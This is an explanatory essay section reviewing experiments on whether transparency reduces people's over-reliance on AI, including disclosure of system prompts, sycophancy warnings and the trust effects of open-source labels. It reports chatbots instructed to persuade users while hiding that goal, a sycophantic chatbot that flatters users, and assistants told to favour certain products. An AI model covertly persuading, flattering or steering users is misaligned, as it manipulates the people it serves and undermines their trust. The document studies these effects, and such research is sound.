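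In small and medium mazes, the line showing the AI's route made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance, because solving such a maze is slow but following a line is quick. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. Over-reliance fell to zero when the line was coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

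Transparency can therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes mistakes easy to find. Mazes are an especially favourable case, since anyone who traces an incorrect route will see that it goes through a wall. A chatbot's legal advice can't be checked this way.

The visual-analytics study by Ha and colleagues found that transparency made no significant difference to how often people used an AI's suggestions, how much they trusted the AI or how much they over-relied on it. The study analysed data from 392 people who searched a map of a fictional city for social media posts about an outbreak of illness, 307 of whom got suggestions from the AI. Depending on the group, a suggestion appeared as a plain dot, or with the AI's confidence, the word that had influenced it most, or both, as in "flu, 87%". There was little over-reliance to reduce, however. Even in the harder version of the task, only about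 3% of the suggestions people accepted were irrelevant. People could read any post in full by hovering over it, which probably exposed most mistakes regardless of what the suggestion showed.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested how the amount of explanation affected students' trust in a grading system, but did not measure their reliance on it. Students on an online course graded one another's work, an algorithm produced the final grade, and each student saw one of three levels of explanation. Kizilcec reports that students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less unless they received some explanation of it, and that too much information lowered their trust again. Explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. WARC, a marketing information service, reports that there were 103 students, so at most a few dozen saw each level.

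Kizilcec concluded that interfaces should reveal neither too little nor too much to foster trust. That is reasonable advice for a company that wants satisfied users, but it is less useful for reducing over-trust, because a student with an unfairly low grade might have been better off staying suspicious and complaining.

### Experiments with current chatbots

All of those systems were much simpler than today's AI services. More recent experiments have used language models, and in several of them people said they trusted the model less but behaved much as before.

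*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that lets people ask a language model about research papers and attaches evidence to the individual claims in its answers. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a plainer one. They trusted the model less when they could see the evidence, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A study this small could easily miss a modest change in reliance.

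Sample size is less of a concern in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which had 2,610 participants. They talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters users and tends to agree with them, about a real dilemma involving other people. Participants saw either no label, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about its sycophancy, or a warning about the impact of its sycophancy. The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less. The largest effect was on moral trust, where the average person who saw the sycophancy warning was at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

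The explanations and sources that many chatbots now provide can reduce over-trust or increase it. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer sometimes reveals the mistake, but often it doesn't. In the materials for an experiment described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust when they support the answer only weakly. Readers can discover the weak support by opening the link, but those who only notice that there is a link may become more confident in the answer.

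Srinivasan and Thomason got better results by choosing what to show according to the user's current trust in the AI. Users saw arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance together) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. The approach also worked with a real language model. However, users had to report their trust after every question, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour. A published prompt or program is the same for everyone, so it can't adapt to a user who has become too trusting.

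### Showing people the system prompt

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, come closest to testing the disclosures that companies have made. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, about one of 60 policy proposals. Its system prompt told it to win the person over with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was its goal. The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups:

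- One group saw no disclosure.
- Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, saying that they were talking to an AI.
- The last group saw the same card with more on it. A highlighted box said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and said that it would hide its goal. Below this, the card quoted the first part of the system prompt word for word. The banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

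Without a disclosure, people's support for the proposal rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label it rose by 13.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. With the full card, support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

People who had seen the full card also found the chatbot more manipulative and silently argued against it more. They were not noticeably angrier and didn't end the conversation sooner. They judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and favoured stronger penalties for it.

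This is good evidence that disclosing instructions can change how people respond to a current chatbot. It is weaker evidence for publishing system prompts, because the card also stated the chatbot's purpose in plain language, in a highlighted box above the prompt. People may have responded to the box without reading the prompt, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the box and the prompt. They also had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, whereas a company's published prompt is usually on a page that most users never visit.

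The experiment also measured changes of opinion rather than accuracy. Some of what the chatbot said was presumably true and useful, so people who discounted its arguments may have dismissed good ones along with bad, like the user in the worked example who rejected 12 right answers to avoid three wrong ones.

There seems to be no published experiment that showed users a system prompt, source code or an "open source" label and then measured how many wrong answers they accepted. Research on explanations is the available substitute, but it applies only partly, because an explanation is about one answer while a prompt or program affects all of them. Suppose a phone company's chatbot has the instruction "Recommend the premium plan first." A customer who has read this line has good reason to doubt the chatbot's plan recommendations, but the line won't help her tell whether the chatbot has given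 her the right price for calling home from Turkey.

The maze experiments therefore suggest that publishing a prompt should help mainly with slanted answers, where a single line can expose the slant. Ordinary factual mistakes would be as hard to find as before. The finding about information overload probably applies better to published prompts and code. A formula with eight facts was too much for many people, Anthropic's published prompts are far longer, and source code is even harder for most users to read.

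### What users say they want

Users still say they want to see system prompts. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Those who said it depended often mentioned sensitive subjects, such as medical or legal advice, or cases where the AI had refused a harmless request. But nearly three quarters of all respondents accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks, and more than half accepted that people could misuse the prompts.

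They agreed less on what to show. The full prompt was the most popular choice (27%), followed by a summary (23%). People tended to prefer a summary at the start of a new chat and the full text in the settings. The most popular times for disclosure were first use (60%), after an update (55%) and on request in the settings (55%). The interest in updates suggests that many people would want to know about quiet changes like the one that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026.

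Most respondents (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. One explained that they would not feel confident about how their changes would affect the quality of the answers.

These are stated wishes, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone would read a prompt. The respondents were also fairly frequent users, with 44% using AI at least daily. The survey had explained system prompts and shown examples shortly before asking whether they wanted to see more. People who use a chatbot once a month and have never heard of a system prompt might care less.

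The most popular reason people gave, trust, is a further complication. The survey worded it as "To feel confident the system is being transparent about how it works". People who gave this reason hope that disclosure will reassure them. They might become more cautious if they read the prompt and found something alarming, but they might also feel reassured just because the company had published it.

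### When experts read on users' behalf

Users can benefit from transparency without reading anything themselves if experts inspect a system and report problems to them or the company. After one researcher exposed Grok Build's uploads, xAI turned them off even for users who had never heard of the problem. This made the system safer for those users without changing how much they trusted it.

When the company doesn't fix the problem, the experts' finding has to reach users and change what they do. Some of the experiments above resemble this situation. The note about unusual apartments came from someone who already knew where the model would go wrong. The highlighted box on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card was the sort of sentence an expert could write after reading the chatbot's prompt. The warnings about sycophancy were short summaries of what researchers know about a system's faults.

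The first two of these worked much better than the sycophancy warnings, perhaps because they were more specific. The note concerned the apartment on the screen, and the box named the position that the chatbot was about to defend. People warned that an AI tends to flatter users must still work out whether it is flattering them now, and most probably like to think that it has understood them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways. If specificity does explain the difference, an audit like Lin and colleagues' study of 88 system prompts would help users most if its findings appeared as specific warnings at the relevant moment, such as when a shopping assistant instructed to favour certain brands recommends one of them.

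Experts' findings could also appear as a label on the product. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. One interviewee wanted a central body to issue labels so that people couldn't make up their own. Another worried that technical measurements would overwhelm users or fail to interest them. These are again opinions about labels, so they don't show that a label would lead people to reject more wrong answers.

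### Openness as a badge

A label saying that code is public can also make people less careful. Users who never look at a company's code may hear that it is public, assume that somebody has checked it, and trust the product more.

Even a weak badge effect could outweigh the benefit to the people who do look. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, who accept 80% of its wrong answers. It publishes its code, and 20 of them study it and become so careful that they accept only 40%. The other 980 merely hear about the release and now accept 82%. Average over-reliance rises slightly:

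(20 × 40% + 980 × 82%) / 1,000 ≈ 81.2%

These figures are also invented, but the proportions are plausible, since very few users are likely to read the code. The calculation leaves out the faults that the 20 readers might get the company to fix, and those fixes could easily matter more.

Supporters of openness sometimes present higher trust as one of its benefits. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that 61% of people are ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it, and argues that open source can help by increasing transparency. Higher trust would be a benefit if the systems deserved more trust than they get, but harmful if they didn't.

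Nobody seems to have tested the badge effect directly with an AI service, and the indirect evidence, some of it from research on government decisions, is mixed. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) presented people with scenarios in which an algorithm contributed to a visa refusal or a suspicion of welfare fraud, and compared how making the algorithm accessible and explaining it affected trust. Explanations increased trust more, though the effects varied between scenarios. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in China in 2025. According to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they also found that explanations increase trust, but that accessibility matters too. If people trust an algorithm more because it is open to inspection, whether or not they inspect it, that is close to a badge effect. Neither result shows whether people would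 accept more wrong decisions.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that even the EU's duty to tell people they are talking to an AI could deepen their trust. It cites a Meta-funded study in which people were more likely to trust an application when they knew it used AI. The two large experiments from 2026 don't support this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label had practically no effect on how people felt about the chatbot or how far it persuaded them, and the plain AI label in the sycophancy experiment made no detectable difference either. Telling people that an AI is open source might have more effect, because it sounds like praise, while "this is an AI" is a neutral fact that most people already know.

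*PaperTrail* hints that transparency can reassure people even as it reveals problems. Its developers suggest that people's reliance may have stayed the same because the evidence made them doubt the language model, while the interface's openness made them trust the system as a whole. This is one of their possible explanations, and they did not test it.

Other experiments give less reason to worry. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw eight facts and no formula, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that written maze directions that few people would bother to follow did not lead people to accept more wrong answers than no explanation did. If an explanation worked as a badge, one would expect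 it to have that effect here. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) also describes the evidence that transparency improves trust as limited.

People who already trust AI the most may also be the most exposed to a badge effect. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found that those who knew little about how language models work trusted ChatGPT more than those who knew a lot. The survey can't establish that knowing less causes people to trust more. But people who don't know how a model works are also unlikely to read its source code, and they may not realise how little they could learn from it about the model's answers.

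Researchers could easily test this directly by giving two groups the same chatbot and telling only one group that its code and system prompt are public, with a link to them. They could then count the wrong answers that people in each group accept and record who opens the link. If people who are told about the release but don't open the link accept more wrong answers than the other group, that would be a badge effect. The researchers would also have to account for the possibility that people who open the link may be more careful to begin with.
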